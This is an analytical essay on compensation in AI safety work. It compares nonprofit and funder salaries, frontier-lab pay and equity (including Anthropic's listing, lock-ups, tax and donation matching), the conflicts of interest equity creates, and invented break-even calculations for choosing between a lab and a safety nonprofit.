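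Frugality is an unreliable defence against dishonest people. Before FTX collapsed, people in the effective altruism movement admired Sam Bankman-Fried for driving a Toyota Corolla, and in 2023 a jury convicted him of fraud. Low salaries also don't deter grifters who couldn't earn more elsewhere. Checking people's work and references is a more direct defence, and *Preparing for a Flush Future* recommends that organizations with more money spend some of it on compliance, conflict-of-interest policies and looking into candidates' past misconduct.

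High pay can also hurt a nonprofit's reputation with donors, even when the employee is worth it. When the top salaries in GiveWell's tax filing came up in a forum discussion, the head of a nonprofit in northern Uganda wrote that in each of its first five years, the whole organization had raised less than any one of those salaries. GiveWell's review warned that donors might not like a large pay rise for its chief executive.

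The software engineer replied that most readers would react the same way to a headline about a charity paying engineers $300,000 as to one about $500,000. If so, a charity that already pays $300,000 would do little further harm to its reputation by paying more. But this gives no reason for a charity that pays $90,000 to raise pay to $300,000. The engineer also thought that reputation mattered less to people who expected dangerous AI soon, since they had less time to benefit from future donors' goodwill.

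Charities could also pay full salaries and let staff give some of the money back. A reply in the discussion of *Salary sacrifices are donations* suggested that donors who trust staff more when they make a sacrifice could favour charities whose staff return much of a market salary. Donors would still see the sacrifice, and a founder with three children could keep the full salary. But staff might feel pressure to give, and those who kept their full pay might look less committed.

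### Funders and the charities they fund

In *Offering higher salaries than social-sector peers* (December 2025), the economist Seema Jayachandran questioned whether GiveWell should pay more than similar organizations. Jayachandran accepts that high pay can draw people from companies into charity work, and from other charities to GiveWell when GiveWell would make better use of them. But some employees may stay at GiveWell because another charity would pay them less, even though they think they could do more good there. Jayachandran calls this "job lock", a term that the health-insurance studies in the earlier section use more narrowly.

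A former chief economist of the research organization IDinsight replied that the problem was wider, because funders almost always pay more than the charities they fund, even though, in the economist's view, giving away money is easier and more fun than raising it. The economist had watched talented people steadily leave for funders, including GiveWell and Coefficient Giving. Jayachandran agreed that this was a useful observation. GiveWell's review supports the claim about pay for chief executives, who earned about 41 percent more at the foundations in its comparison group than at the nonprofits.

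Many foundations can pay more because they have large endowments and don't have to raise money each year. Foundations also tend to compare their salaries with those of other foundations. A GiveWell employee said that under its written policy, GiveWell doesn't consider how its pay affects other charities, and a Coefficient Giving grantmaker said staff there regularly compare its pay with pay at foundations and in jobs with similar responsibility. If every funder makes these comparisons, grantmakers can keep earning more than researchers indefinitely, even if nobody decided that they should.

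Mid-career people may have further reasons to prefer a funder. Someone with children and a mortgage might value an employer that will almost certainly exist in ten years, and working at a well-known funder may make it easier to find the next job. A safety nonprofit with reserves for eight months of spending can't offer the same security, even at the same salary.

Jayachandran knew of two recent cases in which charities tried to recruit people from GiveWell and the Gates Foundation who were keen to join. The charities could have afforded to match one person's salary, but the new employee would then have earned more than their supervisor, and the charities couldn't afford to also raise several other salaries.

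Coefficient Giving has tried to make leaving easier by offering modest severance pay to staff who resign. It said several employees had since moved to lower-paid jobs at other nonprofits, though they might have gone anyway. Severance can help with the first few months of lower income, but it doesn't raise the salary in the new job.

The grantmaker also thought that higher pay was good for charities overall. In animal advocacy, for example, the grantmaker said raises seemed to have made organizations more professional and reduced harassment, because employers could more easily replace people who behaved badly. Jayachandran also favours higher pay across the sector and objects mainly to how uneven it is. Jayachandran suggested that GiveWell and Coefficient Giving publish figures on where their staff came from, where they went next and what they earned there. These would help show whether the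 high salaries are mostly adding people to the field who would otherwise work for companies, or whether donors are mostly paying extra to move people from the charities that do the work to the organizations that fund it.

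## Frontier-lab pay and equity since 2022

Frontier labs pay higher salaries than they did in 2022, but most of the growth in their employees' wealth has come from equity. People who joined Anthropic early, on fairly ordinary terms, may now hold tens of millions of dollars in shares. People who join today get a much better initial package but will probably end up with far less.

### Salaries

In July 2023, OpenAI advertised $245,000 to $450,000 plus equity for researchers on Superalignment, a new team meant to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. By late 2025, its base salaries for AI researchers ran from $245,000 to $685,000, according to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site that summarized US visa filings. The top of the range had risen by about half. The comparison is rough because the filings cover every kind of AI research and include only the roughly 60 foreign employees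 OpenAI hired that quarter.

The same filings show base salaries of up to about $500,000 for engineers and $165,000 to $290,000 for sales staff. The sales range may be the better guide for a lawyer or finance manager who wants a non-technical job at a lab.

Advertised pay for safety jobs varies a lot with seniority. In December 2025, OpenAI offered $555,000 plus equity for a head of preparedness, who would run its work on severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. With a 15 percent bonus, the Google DeepMind safety post from the first section would pay $200,100 to $289,800 in cash, so almost anyone in it would earn more cash as a researcher at METR. Any financial advantage to working at DeepMind would come from the Alphabet shares.

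### What the shares became worth

Anthropic and OpenAI were private for most of this period, so the best record of their share values is the price investors paid in each funding round or share sale.

| Date | Anthropic's value | OpenAI's value |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $4 billion | about $29 billion |
| 2024 | about $18 billion | $157 billion |
| Autumn 2025 | $183 billion | $500 billion |
| Autumn 2026 | about $1.5 trillion | about $1.4 trillion (sought) |

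The last Anthropic figure is its value at the November listing, when it priced its shares at $83, above the marketed range of $70 to $78, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The last OpenAI figure is only the valuation at which it was reportedly trying to raise money.

A share gains less value than the company does because the company issues new shares to investors and staff. If a company becomes 100 times as valuable and doubles its number of shares, each share is worth 50 times as much.

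Staff at private companies can usually sell their equity only when the company arranges a sale. OpenAI employees sold about $1.5 billion of equity to the investor SoftBank in late 2024 and about $6.6 billion to a group of investors in October 2025. Anthropic's 2025 buyback was much more limited. Only people with at least two years' service could take part, and each could sell up to a fifth of their equity, capped at $2 million. An early employee's equity could therefore be worth far more than the cash they were able to get from it.

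OpenAI staff still depend on such sales. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that the company wouldn't go public that year because of concerns about AI safety (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). Equity in a private company can also come with unusual conditions. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit documents let it cancel the vested equity of departing staff who refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after they became public.

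Google DeepMind staff have had smaller gains but an easier time selling, because they can trade vested Alphabet shares on the stock market on most days of the year. Alphabet's share price rose to about three and a half times its end-of-2022 level by the end of 2025, which is excellent for a company of that size but far smaller than Anthropic's rise in value.

### The bidding of 2025

Meta's AI models had fallen behind its rivals' by the spring of 2025, and the company tried to catch up by hiring. In June it paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's founder in charge of a new "superintelligence" lab. It then made offers to researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Apple. Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's executives called this misleading and said only a few very senior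 people got anything like it. One 24-year-old researcher reportedly accepted about $250 million over four years.

OpenAI responded that August with special bonuses for about 1,000 researchers and engineers, some worth millions of dollars. Anthropic didn't match individual offers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company paid everyone at the same level on the same terms, and that it would be unfair to pay someone ten times as much as an equally good colleague because Mark Zuckerberg had happened to pick their name.

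These packages are a poor guide to what other people earn, and sometimes to what the recipients earn. A researcher whose Meta package was reportedly worth more than $1 billion left in September 2026 after one year (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). If a $1 billion package vests evenly over four years, someone who leaves after one year gets a quarter of it.

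Meta was mostly bidding for people who could make its models more capable. Safety researchers with the same skills probably gained too, since their employers risked losing them, but there is little reason to think policy or operations staff did.

### Two Anthropic employees

An employee's gain from equity depends mainly on the share price on the day of the grant. Anthropic has issued both restricted stock units and stock options, which let employees buy shares later at a price fixed when the options are granted. Small startups often grant options, then switch to restricted stock units once their shares become expensive.

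This hypothetical example compares an engineer who joined Anthropic in November 2022 with one who joins in December 2026. Both engineers' grants vest over four years, and all the example's figures are invented. The assumed 2022 share price of $0.50 would fit a company worth about $4 billion with half as many shares as Anthropic has now. The assumed 2026 price of $100 is between the $83 listing price and the price of about $114 on the morning of 4 December.

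| | Joined November 2022 | Joined December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Base salary | $250,000 | $350,000 |
| Equity | Options to buy 400,000 shares at $0.50 | 16,000 stock units |
| Value of those shares on joining | $200,000 | $1,600,000 |
| Yearly pay, with shares at that value | $300,000 | $750,000 |
| Whole grant before tax, at $50 a share | $19.8 million | $800,000 |
| Whole grant before tax, at $100 a share | $39.8 million | $1.6 million |
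| Whole grant before tax, at $200 a share | $79.8 million | $3.2 million |

If the first engineer left a job that paid $460,000 in total compensation, they took a 35 percent pay cut to join Anthropic, even counting the options at the full value of the shares. Those options could easily have become worthless. The same $200,000 held in Alphabet shares from the end of 2022 would have grown to about $700,000 by the end of 2025.

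The second engineer earns 63 percent more than in the $460,000 job, and would earn less than before only if the share price fell by more than 70 percent. But they can't expect their $100 shares to grow 200-fold, as the first engineer's 50-cent shares did, because Anthropic would have to become worth around $360 trillion, roughly three times the world's yearly economic output.

### Lock-up and tax

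The first engineer's options have fully vested, but lock-up agreements may prevent them from selling most of the shares for months. According to MarketWatch's list of dates from the prospectus, holders can sell up to 303 million more shares on 15 December, another 303 million on 5 January, and 353 million each on 19 January and 2 February. Including the 315 million that insiders could sell on the first day, the total is about 1.6 billion, roughly a tenth of the 15.5 billion shares that the agreements cover. Another 1.7 billion become available shortly after Anthropic publishes its 2026 results. The main lock-up lasts up to 180 days for most holders and up to 365 for the founders.

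A share price can change a lot in that time. Pau's *Cerebras' Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* describes how shares in the chipmaker Cerebras fell sharply in the six months after its 2026 listing, which hurt employees who had held on to theirs. The second engineer avoids the lock-up if their first shares vest after a year, in December 2027, because even the founders' lock-up will have ended by then.

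Tax can make a fall in the share price worse. Suppose 10,000 stock units vested on 19 November, the first day of trading, when the shares closed at $97.17. The employee would have $971,700 of taxable income and owe about $380,000 in federal tax, which the company would normally cover by keeping some of the shares. If the price had fallen to $60 when the lock-up ended, the 10,000 shares would have been worth $600,000, and the tax would equal 63 percent of that. The employee could deduct the loss on the remaining shares from gains on other investments, but from only $3,000 of salary a year.

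Employees with stock options can sometimes pay much less tax if they have the cash to buy their shares early. Some startups allow this soon after staff join. The 2022 engineer would have spent $200,000 on shares that might have become worthless, with no taxable gain at the time. At $100 a share, the $39.8 million profit would then count as a long-term capital gain, and federal tax at 23.8 percent would be about $9.5 million. If the engineer had instead waited until after the listing to exercise ordinary options, the profit would count as wages and the tax would be about $15.7 million. An engineer with savings could therefore end up $6.2 million better off than a colleague with the same grant and a large mortgage.

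The second engineer has no such choice. If $400,000 of stock units vest in the first year on top of the $350,000 salary, the engineer owes about $151,000 in federal tax on them and keeps $249,000. Both engineers would also owe state tax in California.

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), employees other than the co-founders can also hold Class E shares, which carry a vote on certain matters but no economic rights, and so do not add to pay.

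### What $107,000 a month measures

Anthropic reported $1.7 billion of employee compensation expenses for the third quarter of 2026 in its updated prospectus. Kabir gives the average as $106,920 per employee per month, or about $1.28 million a year. This average is an accounting expense, not a salary, and it doesn't show what a new recruit would be offered.

Compensation expense normally includes salaries, bonuses, benefits, the employer's payroll taxes and the cost of share awards. Salaries alone are very unlikely to average $1.28 million, so shares probably make up most of the total.

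Under American accounting rules, companies generally value a share award on the grant date and spread that cost over the years in which the employee earns it. Later rises in the share price don't change the cost. In the example, the 2022 engineer's equity would add at most about $50,000 a year to Anthropic's expenses, although it is now worth nearly $40 million. The 2026 engineer's would add about $400,000. The figure of $107,000 a month is therefore a very poor measure of how rich the early staff have become, and it rises when Anthropic makes new grants at high prices.

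If an award vests only once a company lists, the company usually records no expense for it until the listing, then records all the expense for work already done in one go. Any Anthropic awards of this kind would be missing from third-quarter expenses and would make fourth-quarter expenses look very large, even if nobody had received a raise.

The number of employees is another source of error. The average of $106,920 a month was calculated by dividing $1.7 billion among 5,300 employees for the whole quarter. That was Anthropic's reported headcount in November, but it had been hiring quickly. If it averaged 4,500 employees over the quarter, the cost would have been about $126,000 a month per employee.

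An average combines senior researchers with recruiters and office staff, so someone's actual offer from Anthropic is a better figure than the average to compare with their current pay.

### OpenAI's £2.3 million average

Ingham reported from the accounts of OpenAI's British subsidiary that its staff costs rose from £60.7 million in 2024 to £258 million in 2025, when it had an average of 110 employees. Staff costs in 2025 averaged about £2.3 million per employee, or $3 million at $1.30 to the pound. Share awards made up £168 million of the total, wages and salaries £87.3 million, and pensions and other costs less than £3 million.

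The wages average about £794,000 (over $1 million) per employee, which can't be typical base pay. The top of OpenAI's base range for researchers in the United States is $685,000, and the British staff include salespeople. The figure probably includes large cash bonuses, perhaps including the ones OpenAI promised during the 2025 bidding.

The subsidiary was also growing fast, which can inflate an average like this because joining bonuses count in full while new hires count only for the part of the year they worked. Someone who joins on 1 October counts as a quarter of an employee, so a £200,000 joining bonus for that person is equivalent to £800,000 per full-year employee.

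Accounting for share awards has a similar effect. When a grant vests in yearly instalments, British accounts commonly treat each instalment as a separate award and spread its cost from the grant date to the day it vests. For a £1 million grant over four years, the cost in the first year is:

£250,000 + £250,000 ÷ 2 + £250,000 ÷ 3 + £250,000 ÷ 4 = about £521,000

The employee receives only £250,000 of shares for that year. A company whose staff are mostly recent recruits can therefore report share costs about twice the value of the shares they earn each year. The cost per person falls later if the company hires fewer people.

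A few very large packages could also account for much of the total. If ten of the 110 employees had cost £15 million each, the other hundred would have averaged £1.08 million, which is still extraordinary pay for London. The average therefore suggests that OpenAI's British staff earn several times the UK AI Security Institute's top technical salary of £145,000, but an applicant should not expect £2.3 million.

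Anthropic's British accounts for 2024 gave a lower average of almost £560,000 per employee, according to City AM's *Anthropic*. That figure also includes social security and pension costs, which employees don't receive as pay. It predates the 2025 bidding for staff, so it can't show which of the two companies pays more now.

### The donation match

The donation match described in the first section, one to one on up to a quarter of an employee's equity, applies to people who joined Anthropic after 2024. Those who joined earlier can pledge up to half their equity, and the company adds three shares for each one they give.

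The two engineers show how much this matters, at $100 a share.

| | Joined November 2022 | Joined December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most that Anthropic will match | 200,000 shares, $20 million | 4,000 shares, $400,000 |
| Anthropic's contribution | $60 million | $400,000 |
| Total for charity | $80 million | $800,000 |

The first engineer can direct 100 times as much to charity, mostly because of the larger equity stake and partly because of the better donation match. For someone who joins mainly to give money away, a 2026 offer is worth far less than a 2022 offer was, even though the advertised package is bigger.

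About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation match. Canelakes cites an estimate that they have pledged about $23 billion of stock, which the company would match with about $53 billion at $95 a share. That is an average match of 2.3 to one, so about two thirds of the pledged stock must come from people on the older terms. The pledges equal about a tenth of the $232 billion of equity that employees reportedly held at the listing.

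The match is expensive for other shareholders. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic's figures for prospective investors included a large non-cash expense connected with this giving.

Amodei has reportedly worried that applicants now care more about the money than the mission (Fore, 2026), and Anthropic's interviews reportedly touch on the subject. Asking whether applicants would give equity away might help the company identify those who care more about the mission, though applicants can easily promise to do so in an interview.

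### How much might reach safety nonprofits

Employee pledges and the company's match are worth about $76 billion at $95 a share. Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. Global health and animal welfare are popular with the same donors, and employees can also give to their old schools. The next table shows what different percentages for AI safety would amount to if the money were spent evenly over ten years.

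| Share given to AI safety | Total | Per year | Compared with METR's 2024 spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $760 million | $76 million | 9 times |
| 5% | $3.8 billion | $380 million | 46 times |
| 20% | $15.2 billion | $1.5 billion | 185 times |

Even the lowest row is a lot of money for a small field, and the highest may be more than it could use well.

Ten years is a guess, but it roughly fits an older estimate. When Anthropic was reportedly raising money at a $60 billion valuation, akrolsmir, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, estimated that employees would give $90 million a year, or $360 million if all of it were matched three to one. The estimate multiplied the valuation by guesses about staff ownership and generosity. Anthropic is now worth about 25 times as much, which would raise the $90 million to about $2.3 billion. At that rate, employees would take ten years to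 give away the $23 billion they have pledged.

The largest uncertainty is the share price. If it halves, so does every figure in the table. Donations will also be delayed, because many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Some will put their shares in donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that give the donor an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money on. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* raises the possibility that staff will buy superyachts instead. This is a real possibility for unpledged shares, but it is less likely for pledged ones because pledges under the match can be legally binding.

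People who study philanthropy disagree about how fast the money will reach charities. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) quotes Adam Nash as saying that people in AI are already giving. Nash runs a company that manages donor-advised funds and works with Anthropic, and it has an interest in the answer. The historian Benjamin Soskis thinks AI donors may feel more urgency than earlier ones, but also notes that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes. Employees who expect dangerous AI within five years have a reason to give soon.

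Two other pools of Anthropic money are larger than the employees' pledges, but nonprofits have even less reason to budget for them. The company has put 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion in late November, into its Public Benefit Fund, but hasn't announced when the fund will pay anything out. The board may add another 2 percent of the company each time the company's value rises by half. The first such increase would come at about $124.50 a share, and the price peaked 33 cents below that on 4 December. The seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, but these pledges aren't legally binding, and Anthropic's filing describes them as "voluntary, revocable".

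Some safety nonprofits, including METR, won't accept money from lab employees. METR could still benefit if lab staff took over funding other charities, leaving foundations with more to give to METR.

A nonprofit that does accept the money has to find people to hire. $380 million a year would pay 760 researchers at $500,000 each, but METR had only 35 staff in the summer of 2026 and was already struggling to recruit. Some of the money would probably go to higher salaries, which might attract a few people who would otherwise join the labs.

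## Choosing between a frontier lab and a lower-paid safety job

Until about 2023, an experienced engineer interested in AI safety usually had to choose between a well-paid ordinary job and a safety job that paid much less. Even joining a frontier lab could mean a pay cut. The hypothetical engineer who left a $460,000 job for Anthropic in 2022 started on 35 percent less, while the one who joins in December 2026 gets $750,000, which is 63 percent more than $460,000. If the lab job is on a safety team, turning it down may now be the biggest financial sacrifice.

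| Lower-paid safety job | Yearly pay | Compared with the $460,000 job | Compared with the $750,000 lab offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented nonprofit job | $230,000 | down 50% | down 69% |
| METR research post, minimum | $285,548 | down 38% | down 62% |
| METR research post, maximum | $503,116 | up 9% | down 33% |
| UK AI Security Institute, top technical salary | about $188,500 | down 59% | down 75% |

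The last column applies only to someone who would otherwise take the lab job. An engineer at the top of METR's range could earn more than they ever have and still make a third less than they would at the lab.

These figures apply to senior technical staff at the best-paying labs. Google DeepMind's advertised safety post pays at most $289,800 in cash, so an engineer earning $460,000 would need about $170,000 a year in Alphabet shares to avoid a cut. A law partner earning $1.2 million would probably take a large cut at any lab.

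### What lab pay makes possible

Someone who can't afford the nonprofit job today could work at a lab first, save the extra pay, and move later. In a state that doesn't tax wages, a single engineer would keep about $495,000 of the lab's $750,000 after federal taxes, compared with $170,000 of the nonprofit's $230,000. Saving the difference for two years would produce $650,000, enough to pay $40,000 a year for a grandparent's care for 16 years.

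The danger is that spending rises with income. An engineer who buys a house that only a lab salary can pay for may find it harder to leave the lab. One Anthropic recruit planned for this by trying to keep personal spending and commitments low enough to be comfortable resigning or seeing the shares lose value.

Lab staff can also give far more to charity, and their employer may match some of their donations. But a charity that depends on money from a lab's employees may hesitate to criticize that lab, which is presumably one reason METR declines such donations. Donors can partly avoid this problem by funding work that doesn't involve judging labs, such as training new researchers.

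### Shares and judgement

Shares can affect a safety researcher's decisions because the researcher loses money if the share price falls and gives up any unvested shares by resigning. After a year at Anthropic, the 2026 engineer would have 12,000 unvested shares, worth $1.2 million at $100 each. A 10 percent fall in the price would reduce their value by $120,000, and the engineer would lose all of them by resigning in protest.

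Few researchers could move the share price of a company worth $1.5 trillion. A conflict of interest is more likely to matter in small decisions, such as whether an ambiguous test result is worrying enough to delay a launch. Someone who would never hide clear evidence of danger might still slightly underestimate the danger when the evidence is unclear.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). If the invented engineer's grant vested evenly, the first six months' shares would be worth $200,000, and leaving two months early would forfeit all of them. Coxon told Axios that leaving early meant he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still held equity in OpenAI, a previous employer, but warning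 that AI could kill everyone seems unlikely to raise the value of that equity.

Other researchers had resigned from Google over safety after years there, presumably once much of their stock had vested. People may find it easier to leave if they can sell vested shares and live on the proceeds.

Lab pay doesn't stop all staff from speaking out. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon's warning, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in an open letter to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of AI development.

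The letter is good evidence that many employees will voice general fears about AI, but weaker evidence about decisions that would cost their own employer money. It asked for preparations that would apply to every company and didn't call for anyone to slow down now.

One Anthropic employee with equity wrote that they had hardly ever thought about its value when arguing internally for steps that would cost the company money. A critic answered that people don't notice everything that influences them. Others thought that friends and colleagues could bias someone more than equity does. An employee with equity may also be more persuasive inside the company, because they can tell colleagues that a costly safety measure will hurt their own finances too.

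Labs could reduce the conflict of interest by paying safety staff the same total, but all in cash. This would remove their stake in the share price, though they might still fear losing a very high salary. Paying them less could backfire, because researchers who care about both safety and money might switch to making models more capable.

Lab pay can also influence people who don't work at a lab. Akash, a forum contributor, thinks many people entering AI safety hope to work at a lab and believe that a reputation for criticizing labs would end their chances. A nonprofit researcher earning $230,000 may therefore have a financial reason to avoid criticizing labs.

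### Jay Bailey's plan to give the extra pay away

Jay Bailey was applying for several jobs, including one on a safety team at Google DeepMind, and worried that the money might sway the decision. So Bailey promised several close friends and relatives to donate any frontier lab pay above what a less lucrative job would have offered. Bailey also gave other people permission to ask about whether Bailey was keeping the promise.

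The lab job lost much of its appeal almost immediately. Bailey had no offer yet, already lived well below their means, and had not previously noticed the money affecting their thinking. Bailey now recommends the same commitment to anyone considering a lab job as a way to reduce the risk of human extinction.

One reply suggested that Bailey might have been reacting to the thought of handing over a huge sum, which can feel like a loss even to someone who doesn't need the money. If so, the plan makes the salary seem more important than it was. A gentler test would be to imagine both employers paid the same and ask which job looked better.

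The plan would remove most of the temptation to take a lab job for personal spending, but several other influences would remain:

- **The donations themselves.** Someone who has promised their shares to charity still wants the shares to be valuable. If the 2026 engineer pledged all 12,000 unvested shares, a 10 percent fall in the price would cost charities $120,000. A very altruistic person might mind that more than losing the money personally.
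- **Status and friendships.** Donating pay does nothing about the prestige of working at a lab or the wish to agree with colleagues.
- **The choice of baseline.** An engineer on $750,000 who names the $230,000 nonprofit job as the alternative has $520,000 a year of extra pay to give away, before tax. If they name the old $460,000 job, they have only $290,000.
- **Later changes of mind.** A promise to friends is easier to break than a legal pledge, especially when the shares have tripled in value or a child has arrived.

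A strict version also wouldn't ease household constraints, since the engineer couldn't use the lab's money for a grandparent's care. Before starting work, they could instead choose a fixed amount to keep for specific costs and commit to donating the rest. This would weaken the plan a little, but more people with families could use it.

The commitment is probably most useful before someone accepts an offer, when it can help them see how much the money is affecting their choice. It is less reliable for correcting bias over several years at a lab.

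### Working where the models are built

People who favour lab jobs doubt that anyone can make the most advanced AI safe if the companies building it employ no safety researchers. Labs also have far more computing power than nonprofits. Some safety researchers at labs say this helps their work a great deal, while many elsewhere don't feel short of computing power, perhaps because they have chosen projects that need less.

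Another advantage of a frontier lab is access to unreleased models. Bharat Chandar and Kevin Frazier (2026) note in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that OpenAI researchers can use models months ahead of the public ones. For the median researcher there, AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour. A nonprofit researcher without those models might discover a problem only after the public has been exposed to it.

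The main objection is that labs exist to make AI more capable, and safety staff may help them do it. Bailey lists three ways this could happen. A lab could use safety research mostly to improve its products. It could steer safety staff towards problems that threaten its reputation or profits but have little to do with extinction. Or a researcher could gradually come to believe, wrongly, that the dangers are easy to manage, and then drift into either kind of work.

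One commenter replied that the lab would hire somebody else if Bailey declined, so Bailey could make things worse only by being less competent than that person. But this reduces the benefit of joining about as much as the harm, because Bailey would add little safety if the other candidate were nearly as good.

Bailey also pointed out that a lab job that reduces risk is still the wrong choice if the best alternative would do more good. Bailey's alternative was a job at Australia's new AI safety institute, which Bailey expected to take and was waiting for security clearance to start.

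Working at a company doesn't guarantee influence over it. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner describes trying to stop Google from signing an AI deal with the Pentagon. Turner lobbied senior people, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and proposed a framework that was never evaluated, but Google signed the deal. An employee may have much more say over a safety test than over a defence contract, so Turner's experience is better evidence about influence over company policy than over technical work. Coxon, who also resigned, had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that it would.

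### Who is left to check the labs

A lab that hires a safety researcher from a nonprofit, university or government can weaken the organizations that are supposed to check its work. Chandar and Frazier chose to stay at Stanford and the University of Texas while friends and colleagues left academic posts. They fear that expertise is becoming concentrated in what they call the "Silicon Tower", leaving society with too few people who understand AI well enough to govern it.

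Some of the academics who leave are prominent. Tiku (2026) reports in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that Jacob Tsimerman announced a move to OpenAI's safety division minutes after receiving mathematics' most prestigious award. Google and Anthropic had also hired three leading economics professors since May to study AI's effect on jobs. The economists may learn things they could not learn at a university, but some observers worry that working for a company will distort their research.

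Bruce Schneier, in *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, warns universities and mission-driven laboratories against competing with technology companies on pay, partly because pay within academia is already becoming more unequal. They would also struggle to match the companies' offers. Raising ten researchers from $230,000 to the hypothetical lab offer of $750,000 would cost $5.2 million a year, almost two thirds of METR's total spending in 2024.

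Geoffrey Irving worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute. In July 2026, he argued that holding a unique senior post outside the labs matters more than being one of many people inside them.

As an invented example, suppose a good research director would make a 50-person institute 10 percent more effective than the next-best candidate would. That gain would equal the work of about five extra researchers. If the same person became the 101st safety researcher at a lab, they would add roughly one researcher's work, minus what the lab's next choice would have done.

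The argument depends on the post being hard to fill and on the institute having real influence. It doesn't apply to someone whose outside offer is for one of twenty similar junior jobs. It could also fail if a lab researcher, with better models and more computing power, can do several times as much useful work as someone outside.

Joe Benton, who had run one of Anthropic's safety research teams, and Josh Engels, who had been a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, chose work outside the labs in September 2026. They said they were moving to METR to investigate cases where AI systems depart from what people asked for or intended. Both gave interviews to NBC News and called for companies to be more open about such incidents, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026).

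In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. Many of Benton's former colleagues want to do the right thing but feel trapped. If their company stops, less careful people may take its place, and if it continues, they may take part in enormous harm. Benton doubts that governments will slow AI down while only the companies can see how fast it is advancing, and wants METR's work to show that outsiders can check the companies.

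Benton doesn't mention pay in the essay, so it is unclear how much the move cost. A researcher who leaves with several million dollars in vested shares can accept METR's salary far more easily than a recent hire with student loans. Someone who keeps those shares also has a financial interest in a company that METR may investigate.

Cases like these can't show how common such moves are, because journalists are more likely to report a resignation over human extinction than a safety researcher's decision to stay another year. The available figures on staff movements mostly cover moves between companies. In 2025, engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI, and the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to one, according to data from the investment firm SignalFire reported by Fortune (2025). Those ratios don't include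 people who went to nonprofits. Labs could show how common such moves are by publishing how many safety staff leave each year and what kind of employer they join.

Even rare moves could matter to a small nonprofit. Benton and Engels would add almost 6 percent to METR's summer staff of 35. Twenty such recruits would increase it by more than half, while losing them would shrink Anthropic, which has about 5,300 employees, by about 0.4 percent.

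### How large a donation would make up the difference

An engineer choosing between a lab and a nonprofit can estimate how much they would have to donate from their lab salary to do as much good as at the nonprofit. According to a reply to Bailey, if the two jobs are about equally useful and some good projects lack only money, the extra donations could make the lab the much better choice.

The calculation needs five inputs. All the values here are invented, and each is for one year.

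| Input | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| W | Value of the engineer's work at the nonprofit | $600,000 |
| N | Value of the next-best candidate's work there | $500,000 |
| S | Nonprofit salary | $230,000 |
| L | Value the engineer adds at the lab, compared with whoever the lab would otherwise hire | Varies |
| k | Good done by an extra donated dollar, compared with a dollar given to a charity short of money | 1 or 0.5 |

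If the nonprofit would hire the next-best candidate at the same salary, it loses only the difference between the two people's work:

Break-even donation = (W − N − L) ÷ k

If nobody suitable would take the job, the nonprofit loses all of the engineer's work but keeps the salary:

Break-even donation = (W − L) ÷ k − S

The next table gives the results, assuming that the engineer donates to the same nonprofit.

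| Nonprofit's position | Lab work adds $300,000 of value | Lab work adds nothing | Lab work does $300,000 of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another good candidate is available | No donation needed | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| No other candidate, extra money fully useful | $70,000 | $370,000 | $670,000 |
| No other candidate, extra money half as useful | $370,000 | $970,000 | $1,570,000 |

A shortage of people raises the break-even donation from $100,000 to $970,000 when the lab work itself adds nothing. The nonprofit loses more when the engineer goes to the lab because it can't replace them, and each donated dollar makes up for less of that loss because the nonprofit has trouble turning money into work.

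If the engineer followed Bailey's rule and lived on the nonprofit's take-home pay of $170,000, they could donate about $475,000 a year at 2026 federal tax rates, because the donations would greatly reduce their income tax. Anthropic's match would add about $100,000, bringing the total to about $575,000, enough for six of the nine cases in the table.

An engineer who donated a tenth of the lab package ($75,000), all in matched shares, would send $150,000 to charity. This covers only three cases. Someone who takes the lab job in order to give should therefore decide how much they will actually give before doing the calculation.

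If the share price were $50 instead of $100, the engineer could give at most about $350,000 to charity, including the match, while living on $170,000. That is just below the $370,000 needed when the nonprofit has no other candidate, can fully use the money, and the lab work adds nothing.

The engineer doesn't have to donate to the nonprofit whose job they declined. If that nonprofit is short of people but another charity is short of money, giving to the other charity would lower the break-even donation from $970,000 to $485,000, which the engineer could afford at $100 a share. Someone who turned down METR would have to give elsewhere anyway.

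Finding such a charity may become harder as other lab employees start giving away the $23 billion they have reportedly pledged. If most safety nonprofits end up with plenty of money but too few experienced staff, they will benefit less from another donor and more from another capable recruit. An engineer who expects this could reasonably choose the nonprofit, even if the same reasoning would have led them to the lab a few years earlier.
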